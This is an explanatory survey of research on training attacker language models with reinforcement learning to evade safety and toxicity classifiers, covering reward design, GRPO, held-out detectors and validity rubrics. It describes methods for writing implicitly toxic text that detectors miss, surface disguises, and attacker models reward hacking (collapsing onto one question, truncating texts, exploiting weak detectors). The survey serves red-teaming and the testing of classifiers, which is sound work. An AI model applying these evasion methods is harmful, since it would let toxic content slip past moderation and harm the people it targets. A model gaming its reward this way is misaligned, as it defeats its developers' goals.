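# Trained attacker models for testing safety classifiers: evading detection while keeping outputs valid

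## What the attacker is trained to do, and what makes an attack valid

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a text and labels it harmful or acceptable. Online platforms use these classifiers to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to screen what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Every classifier misses some harmful texts. One way to find these texts is to train a language model, called the attacker model, to write them. During training, the attacker's score rises whenever the classifier under test, known as the target classifier or the detector, accepts one of the attacker's texts.

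An attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts the text and the text is valid, meaning that it is what the test requires. For a toxicity detector, a valid text is readable, relevant and toxic. The central difficulty of the method is that an attacker rewarded only for acceptance can score perfectly by writing harmless text or nonsense. The classifier is right to accept such text, so the attacker's developers learn nothing about the classifier.

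### What a classifier puts out, and how developers look for its misses

A classifier takes in a text and, in some designs, the preceding conversation, and outputs either a score, usually between 0 and 1, or only a label. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) attacked five toxicity classifiers. Four gave scores, among them Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation service, and the fifth, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge toxicity, gave only a label. A threshold turns a score into a label. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied a threshold of 0.5 to the Moderation service's highest score in any category of harm. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but raises more false alarms, so whether a harmful text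 counts as missed depends on the threshold.

Developers usually count a classifier's misses on a fixed test set of human-labelled texts, but a good result there may not carry over to texts from another source. Wen and colleagues tested a classifier trained on BAD, a set of dialogues in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots. It missed 25% of the toxic texts in that set, 64% of the toxic replies that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote on request, and 90% of those from an attacker they had trained. The last figure overstates how well the method works, because this classifier's score was part of the attacker's reward. The language model instructed to act as a classifier, which played no part in the reward, missed 26%, 58% and 63%. Most of that increase came from using texts written by a language model, and reinforcement learning added five percentage points.

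*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with public test sets that were already difficult for detectors. It tested seven detectors (two commercial moderation services and five large language models) on five public sets of toxic Chinese posts. On average, the detectors missed between 52% and 60% of each set. They missed just under 60% of the toxic texts from an attacker that had received only supervised training, about the same as for the hardest public set, and 68% after the attacker was trained with reinforcement learning.

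Fixed sets also have labelling problems. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, attributes a substantial portion of the classifier's apparent misses to debatable labels. Other apparent misses were short fragments such as "Are you doing well today?", which annotators had marked unsafe because of the surrounding conversation. So even before anyone trains an attacker, it can be unclear whether a missed text was harmful.

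### From swapped words to trained attackers

Most earlier automated attacks on text classifiers started with a text that the classifier labelled correctly and changed it piece by piece. A program replaced a character or swapped a word for a synonym, queried the classifier again, and repeated this until the label changed or the permitted changes ran out. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of word-substitution attacks: a definition of success, a list of allowed changes, a set of constraints on the result, and a search method.

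Searching for word swaps one at a time is slow. In Roth and colleagues' comparison on a set of film reviews, the most successful attack of this kind fooled a sentiment classifier on 93.9% of the reviews, with an average of 976 queries per review. The attacker model they trained fooled it on 85.5% with 48 queries, not counting the queries used in training. Swapping words one at a time also rules out most paraphrases and changes of style.

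Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that earlier methods tended to find arbitrary changes, such as one altered character, or unintelligible strings, and that developers could learn little from either about where and why a model fails. Human testers can write natural attacks, and having them do so is known as red teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 such attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. But human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of failures they find.

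Perez and colleagues used one language model to question another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. An attacker built on the same underlying model wrote questions to open a conversation, the chatbot replied, and a smaller classifier judged whether the reply was offensive. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning, the share passed 40% at the most aggressive setting. But the attacker had settled on variations of one successful question, and 78% of its questions at that setting contained the word "invisible". Beutel and colleagues later found the same tendency when they trained an attacker in this way against a 2024 model. It succeeded on 96% of attempts, with almost no variety among them.

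### Three arrangements and their standards of validity

The 2022 experiment tested the chatbot and used the classifier as the judge. Other researchers have since used the same method to test the classifier itself, with the attacker either writing harmful texts or rewording existing ones. The criteria for a valid output depend on the setup.

| Arrangement | What the attacker writes | The attack succeeds when | The output is valid when |
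|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | A new harmful text | The detector accepts the text | The text is harmful, readable and relevant to its context |
| Rewriting | A new version of a given text | The detector's label flips | The meaning and the true label have stayed the same |
| System probing | An input to a chatbot or other guarded system | The system gives a harmful response | The response is the harm that the test asked about, and the input is realistic enough for the purpose of the test |

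Both Wen and colleagues and Kang and colleagues use direct writing. Their attackers receive a query or a piece of discussion and write a reply that expresses hostility implicitly, through sarcasm, euphemism or insinuation instead of abusive words. A valid reply must be readable, because a meaningless string would not be harmful. Relevance also matters, because an implied meaning often depends on what came before it. Kang and colleagues started with standalone toxic posts, had a language model generate a plausible context for each, and discarded pairs that did not fit together.

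The detector's score cannot ensure that an attack is valid, because harmless text and well-disguised hostility both receive low toxicity scores. Wen and colleagues found that a reward built from the score alone steers the attacker mainly towards harmless text. Toxicity therefore has to be judged separately. Wen and colleagues hired three annotators to judge each reply, and Kang and colleagues count a miss only when a separate toxicity judge, not used in the training reward, has found the text toxic.

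A rewriting attack starts from a text whose correct label is known, so its validity depends on how the rewrite compares with the original. One example comes from Roth and colleagues, who worked on sentiment rather than safety. An original review complained that a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", and during training their attacker rewrote it to say that the film did hit the bull's-eye. The rewrite is fluent and close to the original in wording, but it is not a valid attack, because the review is now positive and a classifier that labels it positive is correct.

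Automatic checks catch only some of these cases. Roth and colleagues screened every rewrite for contradiction, similarity of meaning and acceptable grammar, then asked people to label a small sample of those that had passed and had fooled the classifier. Only 59% had kept their original label, so roughly two in five apparent successes in this sample were not mistakes by the classifier. For the strongest word-substitution attack in their comparison, 50% had kept the label. The paraphrasing model they started from kept the label every time, but fooled the classifier only about an eighth as often. They warn that such rates vary a good deal with the labellers' instructions and strictness.

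*DARWIN* (2026) rewrites prompts to attack a guard model, a classifier that screens prompts before a chatbot answers them. It disguises both harmful and harmless prompts while trying to keep their original intent. Getting the guard to block a disguised harmless prompt is also a valid attack, because the block is a false positive. The guard should be trained on both kinds, because if elaborate formats appeared only in harmful prompts, it could learn to block prompts for their format regardless of intent.

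In system probing, the harm lies in the system's response, and the attacker's own text may be harmless. At most 19% of the questions from Perez and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attackers were offensive, compared with 36% of those written by human adversaries. The input doesn't have to make sense either. Some search methods use a model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output, to find strings that no person would type but that still draw harmful responses. Such a string exposes a real fault in the system, so an attack can be valid without being fluent, though fluency makes it more realistic.

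Researchers have generally required attacks to be in natural language. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed test cases because these represent failures that users may encounter. They used a crude rule that gave any output without a question mark a reward of −3. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for gibberish in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* because they were simulating people who give instructions to a chatbot. Beutel and colleagues consider unnatural strings useful for learning the limits of a model's robustness, but trained their own attacker towards requests that a real user might send. The choice depends on whom the developer is worried about. A developer who expects adversaries who use their own software has less reason to insist on natural language.

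The response must also contain the specific harm being tested for. Beutel and colleagues gave their attackers a specific goal for each attempt. The attacker with the 96% success rate had learned only from general moderation scores, and when a grader checked its results against the individual goals, its success rate was zero. It had found a way to elicit unsafe responses of some kind regardless of the goal. *CHASE* (2026) addresses this problem in a system where an attacker rewrites harmful requests for a defending model. Besides scoring the defender's response, it uses an independent judge to rate how faithfully the rewritten request preserves the original intent.

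### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

All three arrangements train the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scores on its own attempts, without a correct answer to copy. The attacker is the policy: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible text. It writes a text, a reward function scores it, and training adjusts the probabilities so that high-scoring texts become more likely. For attacks on a classifier, the score usually combines an evasion reward, which rises when the classifier accepts the text, with a validity reward (often called the quality reward), which rises when the output is valid. Before this stage, most researchers give the attacker a warm start, a round of supervised training on examples of the task, because reinforcement learning can't make good attacks more likely if the model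 never produces one.

Training algorithms use the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward expected for that prompt, because a score of 0.6 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and disappointing for an easy one. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. Roth et al. estimated the expected reward by averaging the rewards for a set of the attacker's rewrites of the same sentence. Wen et al. and Hong et al. used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which normally trains an additional network to predict the reward and limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

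Kang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dispenses with the additional network. The attacker writes several outputs for one prompt, and the algorithm compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four outputs receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are very nearly +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four outputs receive 1, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from their rewards.

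One more term appears in nearly all of these systems. The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, is a cost that grows as the attacker's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the attacker as it stood after its warm start. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ the attacker, $\pi_{ref}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average, over texts that the attacker writes, of the logarithm of the attacker's probability for the text minus the logarithm of the reference model's. A text that the attacker has made eight times as likely as it was under the reference model contributes ln 8, or about 2.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Wen and colleagues chose, that takes about 0.2 off the reward.

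The penalty discourages broken language, and Perez and colleagues used it to try to stop their attacker from collapsing onto a single question, with the limited success described above. It can't replace a validity reward, because it will often be small for text that is useless as an attack. A polite remark about the weather, for example, is ordinary language for most reference models.

### Reward hacking

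A reward stands in for a goal that researchers cannot compute directly, and reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without achieving that goal. Roth and colleagues saw a simple case early in their project. Their attacker sometimes cut a negative review down to a couple of words, in one example just the film's title. Such a text contains nothing negative, so a classifier is right to stop calling it negative. They then required each rewrite to stay within 30 characters of the original's length. They also barred the attacker from beginning or ending a sentence with words like "nonetheless", which it had found would soften almost any text. They acknowledge that their constraints still let some bad examples through.

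In system probing, the attacker has a different shortcut. It is rewarded when the judge labels a response harmful, so a false alarm by the judge earns the same reward as a weakness in the chatbot. Beutel and colleagues name this as an open problem for the field.

Hong and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell faults in a chatbot from faults in the classifier that scores it. Their attacker found 196 prompts that led Llama 2, a chatbot its developers had trained heavily against toxic output, to give replies that a classifier scored as toxic. The four replies printed in the body of the paper look harmless. One, scored at 94% toxic, politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor. Sixteen people who tried to provoke the same chatbot, with 100 attempts between them, never got a score above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence for the strength of automated testing,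 and they may be right. But the attacker also had far more attempts, some 40,000 if the run matched the paper's other tests of this type, and it received the classifier's score after each one, which is the feedback a model would need to learn the classifier's quirks. Without human labels for the 196 replies, we cannot tell how many were actually toxic.

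## How a trained attacker is built and what signal the classifier gives it

Developers usually build an attacker model in two stages, a warm start followed by reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues built an English attacker this way in 2023. In 2026, Kang and colleagues used the same two stages for their Chinese Implicit Toxicity Attack (CITA) and added a third that alters the surface form of the finished text.

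### The warm start

Wen and colleagues took the crowdworkers' lines from the BAD dialogues as their queries, dropped empty greetings, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write implicitly toxic replies to 14,712 of them. They then trained LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to reproduce these replies by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the query, $y_t$ is word number $t$ of the reply and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that word. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each word that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote.

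After the warm start, the LLaMA model closely matched GPT-3.5-turbo. Human annotators judged 54% of its replies toxic, against 57% of GPT-3.5-turbo's, and the BAD classifier missed 64% of the toxic replies from each. The warm start therefore did not improve on GPT-3.5-turbo's skill at evasion, but it gave Wen and colleagues a model with the same skill whose weights they could keep training.

Kang and colleagues collected 16,340 human-written toxic posts from five public Chinese datasets, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a context to go before each one. Filtering left 13,603 pairs of context and reply, 12,242 for training and 1,361 for testing. They trained their attacker, the open model Qwen3-8B, on the training pairs for three passes. It then wrote a toxic reply to 725 of the test contexts. The posts included direct insults as well as sarcasm, so this attacker started from examples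 that were less consistently implicit than LLaMA-13B's.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In the second stage, Wen and colleagues trained their attacker with PPO on 22,441 queries. A separately trained model provided the validity reward by scoring how implicitly toxic each reply was. From that score they subtracted the KL penalty and five times the BAD classifier's probability that the reply was toxic. Each experiment took no more than a day on eight GPUs.

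Attackers are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a classifier misses. Both teams calculate it over toxic replies only, so harmless replies don't count as successes. Averaged over five classifiers, the ASR of Wen and colleagues' attacker rose from 77% after the warm start to 87% after reinforcement learning. They also tried a simpler method: the warm-started model wrote five replies to each query, and they gave it more supervised training on the one the reward model ranked first. This raised the average ASR to about 79%, a gain roughly a quarter as large as the one from reinforcement learning.

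In CITA, GRPO compares eight replies to each context, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 measured from the warm-started model. One pass over 12,242 contexts produces about 98,000 replies. GPT-4o-mini grades the quality of each reply and labels it safe or toxic, and the label gives the evasion reward. During this stage, the average attack success rate on seven detectors rose from 59.51% to 68.36%, and the number of toxic replies to the test contexts rose from 725 to 1,055. Three annotators rated the implicitness of the replies at 4.00 out of 5, up from 3.47.

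Kang and colleagues sorted the source posts into four types, and the gain depended heavily on the type. GPT-5.4, one of the seven detectors, missed 60% of the toxic replies derived from sarcastic posts after the warm start and 83% after reinforcement learning. For replies derived from posts that attacked someone directly, it missed 44% and 51%. The training seems to have done more to strengthen existing indirectness than to turn open insults into hints.

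When Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, they found that the ASR also rose with the attacker's size, both before and after reinforcement learning. They counted the devices that expressed hostility, such as sarcasm, euphemism and antithesis, in the smallest and largest models' toxic replies to 50 queries. The smallest model averaged 0.89 devices per reply and relied mainly on sarcasm, while the largest averaged 1.40 and often combined several.

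A trained attacker's ASR also depends on how its developers generate text with it. Roth and colleagues generated 48 rewrites of each film review and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. Their success rate was 85.5% with beam search, which follows many of the most probable continuations in parallel, but at most 47% with random sampling. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the published figures come from whichever of three runs did best on a validation set.

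### Rewriting the surface

The third stage of CITA disguises the toxic replies that the attacker has written. Four small models, with 0.6 billion parameters each, change the written form of selected characters in four ways while keeping the sentence understandable to a human reader. Kang and colleagues trained each model on 3,000 pairs of original and disguised posts from an existing dataset. This training uses no classifier, so the rewriting models never receive a reward for evading detection.

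Rewriting raised the average ASR from 68.36% to 69.48%, about an eighth of the earlier gain from reinforcement learning, but it made the text less natural and slightly lowered the ASR on two of the seven detectors. Kang and colleagues therefore treat this stage as a test of how well detectors handle altered spelling, and credit reinforcement learning with most of the overall increase.

The small average gain also depended on careful rewriting. On three of the detectors, the ASR was 59% without rewriting, 61% with the trained rewriting models, and 45% with an untrained version of the same small model. That last figure is below the 48% that these detectors had missed after the warm start. Kang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model applied the changes inconsistently or altered the original harmful meaning.

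### A loop for testing guardrails

Both of these attackers write toxic text directly. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that probes a whole system. The attacker targets financial-services applications with guardrails, filters that check users' requests and a chatbot's answers against a policy.

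In each training round, one model proposes four attack goals, and the attacker writes twelve attacks for each. The 48 attacks go to the system under test, and a scorer rates each result. A program then removes near-duplicates and any attack whose score is unusable. The attacker trains on the remaining attacks in a single update, then writes the next round's attacks with its new weights. The update changes only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, which the program then merges into the model. After 50 rounds, the attacker has written at most 2,400 attacks, far fewer than CITA's 98,000 replies.

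Liu and colleagues start with a version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that an outside developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. They describe no warm start. The attacker's first goals are specific and give it a good deal of guidance, and vaguer goals become available as its successes accumulate. This schedule probably serves part of the same purpose as a warm start, since an attacker that failed at everything in the first rounds would have no successes to learn from.

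Removing near-duplicates partly guards against the collapse onto a single question that Perez and colleagues saw, but it compares only wording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a successful tactic can still crowd out others and that the same goal can recur. They tested the scorers but reported no success rates for the attacker, so the paper is better evidence of how such a loop can go wrong than of how well it works.

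### Forms of the evasion reward

These systems turn a classifier's output into a reward in different ways. The last column of the table shows how each reward responds to a near miss, in which a new version of a text lowers the toxicity score from 0.9 to 0.6, still above the classifier's threshold of 0.5.

| Evasion signal | Reward | What the developer needs | Effect of the near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
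| Label only | +1 if the classifier accepts the text, −1 if it catches it | A label | None: −1 both times |
| Probability penalty | −5 times the probability of toxicity | A probability | Rises from −4.5 to −3.0 |
| Drop in confidence | The fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, times a constant, up to a cap | A probability for each label | Rises with the extra fall of 0.3, unless already at the cap |
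| Graded score | 1 minus a compliance score between 0 and 1 | A scorer suited to the target | Rises if the scorer registers the improvement |

Kang and colleagues train the attacker using only the classifier's label. This works with any detector, including a language model that outputs only "safe" or "toxic". But a text that narrowly fails to evade detection gets the same reward of −1 as an obvious insult, so the reward doesn't show the attacker that it was close.

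The penalty that Wen and colleagues apply rewards near misses. They could use it because they had trained the BAD classifier themselves, a small model with 125 million parameters, and could read its probabilities. The penalty also rewards the attacker for lowering the probability further after a text has passed. Going from 0.4 to 0.1 adds another 1.5 points, and the easiest way to gain them may be to make the text less harmful. With a label-only reward, the attacker gains nothing by making a passing text blander. None of these papers compares the two forms in the same pipeline, so it is unclear which trains the better attacker.

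Roth and colleagues measure the change from the original text, which suits an attacker that rewrites. Their reward is

$$r = \max\big(0,\ \min\big(\alpha,\ \eta\,\delta\,[f(x)_y - f(x')_y]\big)\big)$$

$f(x)_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$ for the original text $x$, and $f(x')_y$ is its confidence in the same label for the rewrite $x'$. The constant $\eta$ scales the difference and $\alpha$ caps it. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes all the validity checks and 0 otherwise. If a valid rewrite lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, the reward is $0.35\eta$, capped at $\alpha$. If it raises the confidence, the reward is zero.

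When the reward is the drop in the classifier's confidence, its maximum depends on how confident the classifier was about the original text. If that confidence was 55%, no rewrite can lower it by more than 55 percentage points. This is one reason to compare each rewrite's reward with the average for rewrites of the same original, as Roth and colleagues do. They tested classifiers of sentiment and question type, so their results apply to safety classifiers only by analogy.

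Liu and colleagues use a compliance score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the system followed its policy fully. They count an attack as successful if the score is below 0.25. When the attacker tries to hide personal information from a detector, the score comes from the detector's confidence values for each piece of the text. When the attacker tries to make a chatbot break a policy, a language model produces the score by grading the chatbot's answer.

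A graded score is especially useful for systems with two barriers, an input filter and a chatbot that may refuse. Suppose the filter blocks nine of twelve attacks and the chatbot refuses the other three. If every failure scores zero, the attacker cannot learn that three of its attacks passed the filter. Liu and colleagues propose an intermediate score for attacks that pass the filter and get a generated response. Their study omits this score because its specialist targets check only the chatbot's output, and the paper doesn't measure how much the score helps.

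Any of these signals can also be false for reasons unrelated to the attack. Liu and colleagues checked the recorded successes from their early tests by hand and found that faults in the evaluation had inflated the count. For instance, a guardrail can be offline or let everything through when it fails. Their loop therefore scores an empty response or an unreadable grade as full compliance, so that it isn't counted as a success, and then drops the attack from the update.

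### When every attack passes

With a label-only reward, what the attacker learns from a GRPO group depends entirely on how many of the outputs pass. If $k$ of the $G$ outputs pass, and the evasion reward is the only reward, the advantages are

$$A_{pass} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{caught} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

leaving out the tiny constant in the denominator. Suppose the attacker writes eight replies, as in CITA. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training strongly favours the rare success. If seven pass, each gets about +0.4 and the one failure gets about −2.6.

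If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing.

Groups in which all eight replies have the same outcome become common as the attacker improves. If each reply passes with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of such a group is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is below 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 66% at 95%. An attacker that passes only 5% of the time also wastes 66% of its groups, which is one reason for the warm start.

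When all eight replies in a CITA group pass the classifier, they receive the same evasion reward. This raises the group's mean by the same amount, so the evasion term cancels out of the advantages and the group trains the attacker on quality alone. This is useful when some replies are better than others. But if all eight are harmless and receive the lowest quality grade, the quality term cancels too, and nothing in the reward steers the attacker away from harmless text.

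Liu and colleagues discard a group as uninformative if the standard deviation of its rewards is below 0.001. For the remaining groups, they add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it to compute advantages. This limits how much GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, which may be only noise in the judge's grading. For example, in a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, a reply that scores 0.01 above the mean gets an advantage of 0.09 instead of 1.

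The other two reward designs are less prone to exact ties, because probabilities are rarely identical. Their rewards can still stop differing enough to be useful. For example, once every rewrite of a text reaches the cap in Roth and colleagues' reward, the average for that text equals the cap, so further successes have no advantage over it.

### Detectors kept out of training

An attacker that trains against one classifier can learn that classifier's peculiarities. This may be what the classifier's developers want, since they are looking for its particular faults. But a high ASR on the training classifier is poor evidence that the texts would fool other detectors. Researchers test this with held-out detectors, which play no part in the reward.

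Wen and colleagues used only the BAD classifier in the reward and tested the attacker on five classifiers. The attack success rate, calculated over toxic replies, rose on all five.

| Classifier | In the reward? | ASR after the warm start | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD classifier | Yes | 64.29% | 90.16% |
| ToxiGen classifier | No | 69.05% | 82.51% |
| Perspective API | No | 97.03% | 99.55% |
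| OpenAI Moderation | No | 94.64% | 97.81% |
| Davinci003, a language model told to judge toxicity | No | 58.34% | 62.85% |

The evidence for transfer is uneven. Among the held-out detectors, the ToxiGen classifier shows by far the largest rise, but it is also the most similar to the training classifier. Wen and colleagues made both by training the same small language model, RoBERTa-base, on different data. Perspective and Moderation already missed nearly everything after the warm start, which left little room for an increase. The 4.5-point rise on Davinci003 could easily be due to chance if the attacker wrote one reply to each of the 311 test queries, because the two rates would then rest on about 168 and 183 toxic replies.

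CITA is a broader test because Kang and colleagues kept all seven of their final detectors out of the reward. Reinforcement learning still raised the attack success rate (ASR) against each detector by 6 to 12 points. There were 725 toxic replies before this stage and 1,055 after it, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Some of the seven detectors are still not fully independent of the training setup. The attacker is a trained version of Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as GPT-4o-mini, the training detector. The largest increases were on these two detectors, at 12.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.6 for GPT-5.4. The average increase on the other five was 7.6 points. This pattern may be a coincidence, since the increase on Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly 10, but it suggests that the figure for unrelated detectors is somewhat below the overall average of 8.9.

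A more serious limitation is that the detectors receive less information than the quality judge. The judge grades each reply together with its context, and gives its top grade to replies whose hostility is apparent only from that context. The detectors receive the reply alone, both in training and in the final test. The reward is therefore highest for replies that are hostile in context but look innocent on their own. Some of the misses may be replies that no reader could identify as toxic without the context. The remedy for those would be to give the detector the conversation rather than to train it better.

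Larger detectors weren't reliably better. Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model did worst, missing 65% of the rewritten texts, while the largest missed 51%. Reinforcement learning also raised the attack success rate more against the largest model (11.6 points) than against the smallest (6.6 points).

### Many goals instead of one detector

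Another way to avoid fitting an attacker to one detector is to change the reward from task to task. NVIDIA researchers Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, where they trained an attacker that probes chatbots to accept any goal stated in plain language. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, and used 15 for training and 6 others for testing. The training goals were mostly kinds of offensive content, while the test goals included malware and code that imports nonexistent software packages.

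For each training goal, a large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions that a judge used to decide whether the chatbot's reply had met the goal. The attacker, again Qwen3-8B, was trained with GRPO on 36,220 prompts that combined the goals with specific examples and suggested disguises. In the best configuration, an output that didn't follow the required format received a reward of −0.2, a well-formed attack that failed received 0, and a successful one received 1.

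On the training goals, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model without training. On the six unseen goals, the rates were 29% and 21%, and a different version trained against another chatbot reached 38%. The first comparison probably overstates the improvement, because a judge scored it with the same questions used for the training reward. Padmakumar and colleagues scored the unseen goals with garak's own detectors, which were not used in training.

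Padmakumar and colleagues first trained an attacker for one goal at a time, with the matching garak detector as the reward. These attackers wrote simpler attacks and exploited the reward more often than the later system did. For example, the malware detector checked only whether the chatbot's reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script, which earned the full reward even though the code was often harmless. If its prompt contained an example attack, the attacker could also learn to repeat the example. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the later system, and suggest that its detailed prompts and varied questions prevented it.

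We can't tell from these experiments how much of the improvement came from replacing the detector. The early runs had only one goal each, and they also used simple pattern-matching programs that inspected the chatbot's reply, rather than trained classifiers that judged the attacker's text. A better detector might have been harder to exploit even with a single goal.

The general-purpose attacker also showed signs of overfitting to its training goals. Three passes over the training prompts gave the best results on those goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. On a few unseen goals, success stayed at zero with or without training because the prompts no longer matched what the garak detector checked for.

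## How the reward checks that an output is still valid

The reward for evasion comes from the target classifier, but a low toxicity score can't show whether a text is harmful. Developers need a second check, and the attacker learns to satisfy whatever that check measures. Published checks range from a language model with a grading scale to a character count. All of them let some invalid texts through, and some also penalise valid ones.

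### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a written grading scale. For CITA, Kang and colleagues gave one to GPT-4o-mini, which reads each reply with its context and returns a single whole number from 1 to 5. The scale covers four properties: whether the reply keeps its harmful intent, how indirectly it expresses that intent, how natural it sounds, and whether it avoids obvious markers such as swear words. The quality reward converts the grade $s$ to a number between 0 and 1:

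$$r_{qual} = \frac{s-1}{4}$$

| Grade | What the reply is like | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hostile, but only a reader who knows the context can tell; otherwise it passes for an ordinary comment | 1 |
| 4 | Natural and mostly indirect; a careful reader notices the sarcasm or bias | 0.75 |
| 3 | Partly indirect; the hostility is fairly easy to spot | 0.5 |
| 2 | Openly hostile, even if it contains no swearing | 0.25 |
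| 1 | Harmless, irrelevant or incoherent, or reliant on swearing and direct insults | 0 |

A friendly reply and a string of insults fail in opposite ways, but both earn the lowest grade, 0, so the quality reward doesn't steer the attacker from one towards the other. Only the evasion reward separates them, and it is higher for the friendly reply.

From grade 2 upwards, a higher grade means that the hostility is better hidden rather than more harmful. This suits CITA, which targets implicit toxicity, but it means the quality reward also partly rewards evasion. A developer who wanted to find any toxic text that a detector misses would need a different scale, because on this one an openly hostile reply earns only a quarter of the maximum, even if the detector misses it.

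The paper describes the grade in two different ways. In the main text, every reply starts at 1 and gains credit for each of the four properties, so a kind remark in natural language would get a reward of 0.5 for sounding natural and having no obvious markers. The judge's instructions instead call for one overall grade, with a 1 for any reply that is harmless or unrelated to the context. This version is much harder to exploit because a harmless reply gets no credit for good style, but it depends on GPT-4o-mini recognising harm correctly.

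It is uncertain how reliably GPT-4o-mini does this. Three annotators rated samples of the attacker's replies on similar properties, and Kang and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.78 for harmfulness, the lowest of the four ratings, but they give no comparable figure for agreement between the annotators and GPT-4o-mini. The attacker's results provide some indirect evidence. After the warm start, it wrote non-toxic replies to 636 of the 1,361 test contexts, and training with the reward reduced this to 306. The reward as a whole therefore pushed the attacker towards toxic text, although more than a fifth of its replies were still invalid.

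One of the paper's worked examples shows that harmful intent can be debatable. The context is a question about whether female graduates in China face discrimination when they look for work. After reinforcement learning, the attacker replies that recruiters take only the prettiest woman. Kang and colleagues present this as implicit gender bias, but it could just as well be a complaint about biased recruiters. If the judge classifies such a reply as hostile and the detector classifies it as a complaint, the attacker earns both rewards even though the detector may be right.

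### Learning a ranking from labelled examples

Wen and colleagues trained a preference model rather than writing a scale. Such a model learns from examples to score one text higher than another, and they trained theirs to rank implicitly toxic replies above both openly abusive and harmless ones.

To collect the examples, they had the attacker write several replies to each query. Annotators often disagreed about which of two replies was better when both were openly abusive or both were free of abusive language, so GPT-3.5-turbo made a simpler judgement: whether each reply was implicitly toxic, explicitly toxic or non-toxic. A program then used these labels to pair the replies, marking the implicitly toxic one as preferred. Replies with the same label counted as equally good.

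The preference model is a copy of the warm-started attacker with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^w) - R(x, y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the query, $y^w$ the winning reply, $y^l$ the losing reply and $R$ the model's score. If the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the winner is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when the winner is two points behind.

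The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The scores therefore have no set level above which a reply is valid. A score of 0 has no fixed meaning either, unlike in CITA, where a quality reward of 0 means that the judge has rejected the reply.

The model also can't be more accurate than its labels. In preliminary tests, GPT-3.5-turbo recognised 68.8% of the toxic replies it had written itself. When Wen and colleagues checked its labels by hand, they found that nearly 30% of the replies it had called non-toxic were implicitly toxic. The two figures are consistent. If 54 of every 100 replies are toxic, as after the warm start, a labeller with this recall misses about 17 of them. Adding the 46 harmless replies gives 63 labelled non-toxic, of which 27% are toxic.

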